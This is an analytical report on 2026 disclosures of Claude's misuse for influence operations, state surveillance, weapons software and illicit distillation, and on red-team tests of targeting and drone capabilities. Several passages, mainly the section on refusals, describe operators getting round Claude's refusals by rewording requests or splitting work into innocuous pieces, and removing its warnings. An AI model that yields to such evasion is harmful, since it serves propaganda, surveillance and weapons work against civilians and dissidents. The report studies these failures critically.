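By 2026 Anthropic was finding larger operations with more varied sponsors.

| Operation | Operator or sponsor | Main audience | Scale | Breakout category | Source of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in Bangui | Politology, a Russian influence network | Central African Republic | Daily output for one FM station | Four | Tip from outside investigators |
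| False news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; clients unknown | United States, Brazil, France, DR Congo | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles | Two | Anthropic |
| Election platform | Operator with alleged links to BBS Bilisim, a Turkish company that denies involvement | Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| State-media news desks | People working for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Four Claude accounts | Not rated | Anthropic |
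| Propaganda institutions | Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Iran and abroad | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three | Anthropic |
| False news for the Awami League | One person; no proof that the party was involved | Rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three | Anthropic |
| Iranian exile opposition | People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization | Iranians at home and abroad | Over 500 channels searched for people to target | Two | Anthropic |
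| Posts on Kenyan politics | One person; sponsor unknown | Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Social media users, UN bodies | About 300 fake accounts | Three | Anthropic |

The highest-rated operation was one of the two that Anthropic found only after a tip. This is some evidence that its own systems can miss important cases, though two tips are too few to estimate how often.

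### A radio station in Bangui

According to Anthropic, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude every day to produce political material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the city. The user supplied topics and talking points that favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts and graphics that looked like the work of local journalists.

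Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It drew up a scoring system for journalists' articles and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. The operator forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

The Category Four rating is based on daily broadcasts and coverage in local news outlets and on Telegram. Anthropic gave no audience figures, and the rating doesn't show how many people listened or whether independent editors found the stories convincing. *Manufacturing enemies* (INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, 2026) found that the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017.

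That investigation drew on 1,400 pages of leaked documents about Politology, formerly Wagner's influence branch. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of it in December 2023. The documents suggest that Politology paid $22,750 for 39 articles in African media about one aid consultant, whom it portrayed as an American spy. A network that owns a station and buys newspaper articles can reach the mainstream media without persuading any editor.

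This is the best supported of the nine attributions. INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices for AI subscriptions, from April and May 2026. INPACT/AEOW matched the email addresses on the invoices to Politology's coordinator in the country. One invoice carried the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui and whom media tied to Politology had attacked. After INPACT/AEOW shared its findings, OpenAI linked the invoices to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended those accounts.

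Anthropic therefore had outside documents that matched the activity it saw on Claude. The two sets of evidence are not fully independent, because INPACT/AEOW both gave Anthropic the tip and confirmed the identities of the people involved. It is also hard to tell from conversations with Claude who controls Politology, so that part of the attribution depends mainly on the leak.

Radio Lengo Songo had dismissed an earlier investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories as "false allegations", according to the network's *Propaganda machine*. After Anthropic's report came out, an opposition platform in the Central African Republic called for an inquiry, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026).

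People did similar work in Bangui before they had AI. Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* describes a man who read the news each morning, wrote articles rebutting Russia's critics and passed them to local newspapers. Each journalist who published one received about €15, compared with a little over €20 for a month's subscription to Claude.

Harouna Drabo, a journalist and expert on information warfare, told INPACT/AEOW that AI greatly reduces the cost of the people, technology and logistics that these operations need. That is plausible for writing and translation, but Claude does not reduce the cost of getting articles published, on which Forbidden Stories found the network often spent more than $300,000 a month.

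### The French agency's news sites

LKM Company created its own outlets because it had no radio station. Anthropic traced about 70 news sites to a single Claude account. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, adding a political slant to suit each country. The articles appeared under invented reporters' names. Each site had a matching X account that shared its articles, and more than 250 other fake accounts added comments.

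The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The agency sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences, so it seems to have had no political cause of its own.

Anthropic concluded that the agency changed sides according to who was paying. That would explain the contradictions, but Anthropic could not confirm that any particular client had ordered the content. The articles were also designed to raise the sites' search rankings, so some may have served mainly to attract traffic.

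The best clue to a possible client is the network's coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). The sites generally supported the DRC's government in its conflict with Rwanda, and most of the fake accounts that first followed the network had ties to the DRC. Anthropic called the coverage a heavy focus, but it counted only 318 articles about the DRC, fewer than 4% of the total. It found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

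Strong technical evidence connects the sites to one another. The agency registered them from France within ten weeks and hosted them together, and on 11 September 2025 several published almost identical articles within three minutes. Anthropic did not explain how it linked the shared account to LKM Company, so outsiders can check the connection between the sites more easily than their ownership.

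### The platform for Malaysian elections

Another operator had Claude build a system that clients could use to run influence campaigns themselves. The operator presented it as a defence against disinformation, but Anthropic found that the operator's own documents advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations.

The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, concentrating on divisions over race, religion and royalty. It managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Users could choose on a dashboard how many artificial views to give a politician's posts. One request was for a million views to support the sitting prime minister. The request doesn't show that the prime minister ordered the views or knew about them.

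The operation also ran a false news site, Malaysia Pulse. It used Claude to rewrite real Malaysian reporting for the site, and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media there after removing any sign of their source. Other documents made allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude searched for supporting evidence and found none.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. The dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, which came from the operator's own software. Even accurate figures would have included the artificial views the platform existed to produce.

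Anthropic reported "clear links" between the operation and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, but did not describe them. The company denied any involvement, knowledge or approval, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). It said it was checking whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without permission, and that it would file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings. If a former associate was responsible, both the links and the denial could be genuine. Anthropic published the operation's web domains and code repositories, which may help an investigator find out who was responsible.

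Malaysian politicians called for an investigation and stronger laws, and the country's communications regulator said it would review the matter, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reported on 18 November that the government had since asked Anthropic for information. Five days later, a deputy minister told parliament that the inquiry had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied, according to Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026).

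The platform's operator had tried to win a contract from the regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. The request for a million artificial views was meant to support the head of the government that the regulator serves.

### Iranian state institutions

The three Iranian accounts used Claude mostly for planning. Anthropic linked them to a body under the culture ministry that sends cultural attachés abroad, a propaganda office in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of a national propaganda organisation. The users described their work as "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", meaning an attempt to shape opinion at home and abroad without military force.

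Claude wrote manuals, planned campaigns, designed false personas and compiled databases of people to target. One user had it prepare official planning documents for the culture ministry, including a nine-part programme for influence abroad and arrangements for the supreme leader's funeral. Anthropic thought this would otherwise have required a fully staffed office.

The Mashhad office ran what it called a content factory, in which dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public statements under personas with no visible connection to those services. The office then paid to promote the rewritten statements across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings.

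The operation worked in six languages and planned to use 20. Anthropic chose Category Three because it saw some of the content on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. But the examples it gave included channels on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service whose users may already have shared those views.

The attribution depends mainly on Anthropic's own data. The users hid their location with software and used foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and their documents carried the institutions' branding. Anthropic also found public sources that confirmed several users' roles, which is useful because people can exaggerate their positions to a chatbot. It did not publish the conversations, so readers have to trust its summary of the most direct evidence. The same state also used Claude to monitor dissidents.

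### Refusals and rewording

Claude objected to parts of several operations. In Bangui, the operator wanted it to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. Claude also questioned the political element in the operator's scoring of journalists, but the operator described that element in neutral terms and kept using it.

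In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised one document as political defamation and refused or partly refused several requests. The operator negotiated milder wording and continued building the same system. Claude resisted less when someone used it to produce material for Russian state media. It marked certain claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

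In these cases Claude was better at recognising a harmful document than a harmful project. Anthropic did not say how many requests Claude refused, or how often rewording a refused request failed, so the examples don't show how much the refusals slowed anyone down.

Better refusals would not have prevented much of the work. INPACT/AEOW pointed out that summarising news and translating articles would not normally trigger a safeguard, though together these tasks can greatly speed up a campaign.

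### More output, but little more audience

AI let small groups produce far more content, but it did not win them readers' trust. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that other platforms have said the same about operations they caught.

Anthropic found that content reached the largest genuine audiences when state media distributed it. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles that appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on the site of RIA Novosti, a Russian news agency. The articles included false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Other users wrote for Sputnik's Spanish and African services, and one prepared captions and scripts for live television.

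Even here, the evidence of reach is patchy. One matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views. Anthropic confirmed that some material went on air, but could not tell how much of the outlets' output Claude had written.

The distinction may depend more on having an established channel than on state ownership. Anthropic gives satellite and shortwave radio as examples of state distribution, but among its nine cases it mentions them only for the exiled Iranian opposition, which runs its own stations. It put that operation in Category Two because the content stayed on the group's own media. The Breakout Scale is designed to detect content that spreads beyond its original accounts, so a group that already has a large audience can get a low rating.

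Anthropic often catches operations before they have time to find an audience, so low engagement doesn't prove that they would have failed. It is also unknown how the same groups would have done without Claude.

An influence operation can get little engagement even if its text is persuasive. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues found that articles written by GPT-3, an early language model, were nearly as persuasive as the original human-written propaganda. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with about 44% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47% of those who read the original. But the researchers supplied the readers, whereas most of the operators using Claude struggled to attract them.

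Some operations need only a small audience. The people linked to the Iranian opposition had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know he was being impersonated. The group also built detailed psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operation's Category Two rating does not capture the danger to anyone in Iran who confided in the impostor.

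The campaign for the United Arab Emirates also sought a small audience. Its operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Anthropic wrote in its list of trends that speakers had delivered such testimony in a live session, but in its account of the case it said it could not confirm that any of the testimony had reached its intended audience.

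## State surveillance and conventional weapons

Iran used Claude to watch its citizens as well as to influence them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that state bodies, their contractors and a commercial spyware vendor had used Claude for surveillance, in operations it investigated between January and July. It also reported for the first time that people had used Claude to develop conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones.

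### A phone surveillance system for Mali

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, it monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. It can recognise someone's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer who is meeting in secret.

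Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, so an officer can get a dossier without showing any legal authority. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists, opposition figures and civil society members.

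Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether Claude wrote the dossiers. Anthropic says in the case study that the consultant directed Claude to generate them, but says in its list of trends that Claude only designed the software. The second version fits the other details better, because the finished platform used local models, which run on the owner's computers. Claude probably designed the software, while another model wrote the dossiers.

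Banning the consultant ended Claude's work on the design but did not stop the surveillance, because the platform did not need a connection to Anthropic. The intelligence service may find it harder to repair or extend the software, though it could turn to another model for that. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company had seen other actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

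AfriqueITNews' *Le Mali a utilisé l'IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026), an editorial in the African technology press, saw the platform as a threat of "cyber-dictature" (cyber-dictatorship). Anthropic did not say how many dossiers the service had produced or whether it had used any of them against someone, so the platform's capabilities are much clearer than the harm it has caused.

### Two Iranian units and one set of files

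Two units in Iran used 16 Claude accounts between them and fed data into the same case-management system, "Arman". A person's file in Arman included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Anthropic had high confidence that the units belonged to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces, partly because they responded to requests from senior officials and vetted candidates for government posts.

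One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though Anthropic did not say how many of these profiles involved Claude. The unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it selected 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to do its engineering. Its main product was a browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but secretly collected the identities of social media users. A member of the unit used the extension to harvest identities in bulk.

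### Chinese briefings on dissidents

In China, officials and contractors mostly used Claude for paperwork. One operator, probably a contractor with government clients, told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" for the Chinese government. Claude turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. It scored each item for political sensitivity and adjusted the wording, such as by changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". The briefings listed dissidents, ethnic minorities and foreign media as threats to stability.

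Anthropic also found three linked users in local security work. A state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and turned its methods into a manual. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a police academy student. After the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

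Anthropic acknowledged that the contractor's briefings involved no new abilities. The briefings mattered because they saved labour. Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Even if governments target the same groups, lower costs can let them watch more people within each group. The frontier red team made this argument in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), noting that people often escape surveillance because analysts' time is expensive, not because their information is secret.

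Anthropic's most striking example of saved labour is a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit, which the company said had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's account of the case does not explain how the company knew the unit's earlier size.

In one Chinese case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to contact people in Syria and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur armed units. Anthropic reported that Claude had helped identify people under financial stress or with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Claude refused several of the worst requests, including one for help with covert interrogation, but it translated replies during live conversations.

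### Why the software requests looked harmless

Surveillance software consists largely of ordinary parts. A phone company needs a searchable database of calls for billing, and a bank may use voice recognition to identify its customers. Claude can infer little about the finished system from a request for either part, so a safeguard that checks one request at a time will miss the system's purpose, as with the dating apps.

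The Iranian cases support this explanation. Claude refused the two units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many of their requests for surveillance tools. Claude also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian actor, who was building spyware. The safeguards were less consistent when that actor divided the work into small tasks.

The explanation is less convincing for some of the Malian work, because removing a court-order check from a program that writes dossiers on citizens is suspicious on its own. Anthropic did not say whether Claude objected or why the company's monitoring did not catch the request.

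### The six weapons cases

Anthropic described six weapons cases. Three were from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. In four cases, people worked on weapons or on software for using them. The other two involved buying goods and gathering intelligence.

| Country | Purpose | Stage | Claude's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A guided rocket, a ballistic missile and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic one | One rocket test, apparently a failure | Wrote and reviewed guidance software |
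| China | A system to intercept torpedoes | Specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages | Drafted and criticised documents, and wrote some software |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions | Designed and wrote the software |
| Russia | A swarm of explosive drones | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real hardware | Wrote and tested the software |
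| Russia | Goods with civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers | Requests to suppliers and tender documents | Found suppliers and drafted paperwork |
| China | Intelligence on foreign directed-energy weapons | Briefings intended for senior leaders | Gathered public information and drafted briefings |

The Yemeni group worked in the north of the country, and Anthropic did not say which armed force, if any, it belonged to. Its ballistic missile had an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

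The Russian drone developers seem to have been freelancers. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so an account's general history may reveal little.

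The person who wrote the Chinese jamming software changed its standard scenario halfway through the project to one with 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this person to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The company was less certain about who was behind the torpedo project. It thought the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not identify which one.

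Separately from the six cases, an Iran-linked actor used Claude to collect and analyse public data on US naval forces and recommend targets. The work had produced targeting handbooks, which included a list of US personnel. Anthropic did not report that anyone had used the handbooks in an attack. It banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities.

### Whether Claude's help mattered

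Anthropic said that the weapons developers already had the necessary expertise and access to hardware, so Claude provided programming labour rather than expertise. Even an experienced weapons team can run short of such labour.

The Yemeni group's behaviour is the best evidence that this labour was valuable. Its members kept using Claude even though it blocked many of their requests, and they went back to it within hours of the failed test to find out what had gone wrong. They probably would not have done this if they had a cheaper or easier way to get the work done.

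However, this doesn't show how much time Claude saved or whether its help improved the rocket. A team of human programmers might have done the same work more slowly, or avoided the mistake that caused the failure. Anthropic labelled some of its diagrams "weapons development uplift", but they map what the actors did with Claude and do not measure how much it helped.

Users could also keep benefiting from Claude's help after a ban. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude, and the developer of the jamming software was running a separate model on an internal network. In *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026), the defence news site TWZ called such uses "a sign of what's to come".

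### The red team's tests of targeting and weapons work

In the evaluations it published alongside the misuse report, the frontier red team had models locate people and write flight software for a simulated drone. It tested several Claude models and some open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. One of the open-weights models was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Task and measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
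|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph: median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating a person's home from their posts: median error | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Flying a drone into a parked, brightly coloured car: success rate | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| The same task across all nine levels of difficulty | 13% | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
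| Dropping a payload near a moving target in gusting wind: success rate | 4% | 7% | 28% | Almost none | Almost none |

For the photograph test, Anthropic compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture was taken. The best players had a median error of 151 kilometres. On that basis, Anthropic wrote that the best models were approaching superhuman ability. The comparison is only approximate, because the players saw street images they could move around in, while the models saw single holiday-style snapshots and other social media photographs.

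The median error on the home-finding test was 20 kilometres, which is close enough to identify a city but not a house. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 people, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. The team thought 23 of those results were mostly luck. Most of the other 112 people had mentioned a street, a campus building or another named place in their posts.

In another test, the models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical set of posts would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read, whereas Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. But other models had written the posts, which the team admitted did not sound entirely natural.

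In the drone tests, each model wrote its own software, flew a simulated drone, studied the results and tried again. The models did well when the target was still and easy to see, but none could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. When the satellite navigation signal was blocked, Opus 5 got within five metres of its destination on only about a third of flights. No model succeeded at the hardest level, where false signals misled the drone.

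The team wrote that models were making "consistent progress" on these tasks. The published scores are weak evidence for that, because they mostly compare larger models with smaller ones rather than newer models with older ones. Where they allow a comparison over time, Mythos Preview often beat the later Mythos 5. Progress is still likely, given how fast models have improved at programming, but showing it would require running the same tests on several generations of models.

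The results for Kimi K3 help explain why bans may work better against some users than others. Kimi K3 was about as good as Sonnet 5 at working out where photographs were taken and somewhat better at locating people from their posts, so someone doing this kind of surveillance could switch from Sonnet to a free model with little loss. A drone developer cut off from Opus 5 would lose much more, at least for now.

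Like the misuse cases, the tests did not measure uplift. The red team called its drone results a floor because the models had no internet access or help from a human engineer. This description is reasonable for the software, but a real drone could also fail in ways a simulation does not include. The company's separate *Project Pilot* used flying drones, but for the simpler task of locating and following a target.

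The two teams relied on each other's evidence. The red team answered doubts about its simulations by saying that Threat Intelligence had found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". Threat Intelligence had found people writing weapons software, but it had no evidence of a working weapon. Its cases show that people want this help, and models did some of the engineering in the red team's tests.

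Anthropic has since added classifiers to block work on weapons and powerful explosives. It expects them to make mistakes, because civilian drones and aircraft use the same engineering.

### Replies and judgements from outside

None of the governments involved appears to have answered these cases in detail. The nearest Chinese response concerned an essay by Dario Amodei, who had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), the head of China's Ministry of State Security named Claude Mythos as a cyber risk the same week. Neither official addressed the surveillance of dissidents.

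Outside evidence supports one of the surveillance cases. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product in 2023, based on a leaked brochure. This makes the link more credible, though the brochure does not show what the account did with Claude.

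Researchers who study military AI have mostly discussed its use by established armed forces. In Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without a human involved in the final decision. The Russian drone swarm would meet that definition if it worked as designed.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, was also concerned about systems that fall just outside such definitions. He told Scientific American that when AI draws up a long list of targets for a person to approve, "you've automated, essentially, the targeting element". His example was Israel's reported use of AI to generate targets, but his concern also applies to the Iran-linked naval handbooks and to the US military's use of Claude.

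### Claude in the US military

The US military uses Claude for some of the tasks that Anthropic condemns in its report. According to the Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, Claude speeds up the analysis of targets in a military system that searches satellite images, drone footage, social media and commercial data. The military also uses Claude to produce intelligence and simulate battles.

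In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* (2026) noted that Anthropic's terms of use prohibit using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance. Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people died in the raid. It was unclear how the forces had used Claude.

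Anthropic answers that it sets limits for the Pentagon too. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) reported Amodei's two "red lines", which ruled out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei explicitly distinguished such surveillance from lawful foreign intelligence work. Anthropic refused to drop these limits, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon that threatened the company's business.

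*Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, welcomed the company's stand as an attempt to limit how customers use its products. Other rights groups thought the limits were too narrow. Four organisations filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon without supporting either side. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they argued that Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons overlooked the danger to civilians when a person still makes the final decision. CADE's *Rights groups warn court of risks from military use of AI* reported that they based their concerns on international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war.

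The flyingpenguin blog post *Amnesty International Report Leaves Door Open for Anthropic Murderbots* made the harsher argument that Anthropic had chosen its limits to avoid legal liability, because an American under surveillance can sue in an American court and a foreigner killed in an airstrike generally cannot. The post did not prove this motive. However, the surveillance limit does protect people in the United States but not foreigners, and a Malian phone user has as much interest in privacy as an American one.

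Anthropic can reasonably distinguish some of its cases from American military work. The Malian platform bypassed a court, and the Chinese briefings targeted people for their opinions. The naval case is harder to distinguish by the task alone, because the Iran-linked analysts were looking for military targets, as American analysts also do. Anthropic's position in that case depends on whom it is willing to help. An American company may choose to support its own country's armed forces, but that is different from a general rule against using Claude for targeting.

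The red team argued that democracies should update laws that relied on surveillance being expensive. Updated laws would strengthen Anthropic's distinction between lawful and unlawful use, but a company cannot guarantee that its customer will respect a limit. In its report on generative AI, *Violations in the Shell* (2026), Amnesty International said that the US government had ignored Anthropic's contractual limits before reports emerged that American forces had used Claude in strikes on Iran. The online discussion *Unlawful by design* quotes this passage.

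## The copying of Claude by Chinese AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of covertly training their own models on Claude's answers. One of them was Moonshot AI, which made the Kimi K3 model in the red team's targeting tests. Anthropic's other misuse investigations were mostly about harm to other people, but this one was about harm to Anthropic itself, and the accused companies compete with it for customers.

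### Ordinary and illicit distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two versions. In the original technique, from 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to all its possible outputs. In the looser sense that most people now use, the student learns from text the teacher writes. Rivals can copy Claude only in the looser sense, because customers see its answers but not the full set of probabilities behind them.

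AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation. Illicit distillation usually involves fraud, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Companies get around this through resellers, who open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys.

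Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests to make the copying harder to detect. Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

A company can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, which some resellers save and sell without telling the users. Lawfare described these records as a by-product of a grey market funded by Chinese customers. If that is right, the resellers would stay in business even if no AI company wanted to copy Claude.

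### From three companies to seven

In its February disclosure, Anthropic accused three companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, but did not say how long the campaigns had lasted.

The September report added Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime, and gave time periods for five companies' campaigns. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's figures and assume that Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns lasted all three months.

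| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Main activity reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude and collected its reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude and collected its reasoning |
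| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Prepared training data and tested hacking abilities |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Ran customers' saved conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given | Bought records of conversations |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Ran a reselling service through a shell company |

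These counts add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold. The copying has probably grown, but we can't calculate how fast from these totals because they cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September count is five times as high, for a period that partly overlaps. Anthropic did not explain the difference. Alibaba may have sent far more requests in the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier requests to it.

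Anthropic said both times that it was highly confident in its attributions, but gave more of its reasons in February. It had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fit its product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

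In September Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared reseller is therefore not enough to identify a company, and readers need to know what other evidence Anthropic had. The evidence against MiniMax is also inconclusive. Anthropic suspected that MiniMax's reselling service existed to collect training data, because it offered only American models and not MiniMax's own. That gives the suspicion some support, but the service may have left out Chinese models because customers in China can reach them without a reseller. Anthropic also did not explain how it had linked the shell company to MiniMax.

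### What an exchange count can't measure

An exchange could be a one-line answer or a step in a long programming task, and Anthropic did not give an average length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, used the February figures to make a rough estimate of the total number of tokens (short pieces of text). Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he got 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

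Lambert thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, one training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, contained 20 billion tokens. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. That judgement does not cover July, when, on the same assumptions, DeepSeek collected 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks.

Much of this text may never have become training material. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal software and research the design of new models, and Xiaomi had it judge the quality of answers. Each of these requests adds one to the count, though such work could be worth more to a company than a copied answer, or much less.

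Lambert wrote that good answers from a teacher model don't guarantee a better student, and that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's output. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and a company can't replace those attempts with Claude's. He thought Anthropic's concern was fair, but did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. In August he added, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the best open-weight models were now strong enough to serve as teachers, which reduces the need for Claude.

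Anthropic disagrees about the size of the benefit. It said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it published no figures with that statement. It also said Alibaba had used the material to train three versions of Qwen. That training took place on Alibaba's systems, so Anthropic may have learned of it from the software that Alibaba was using Claude to build.

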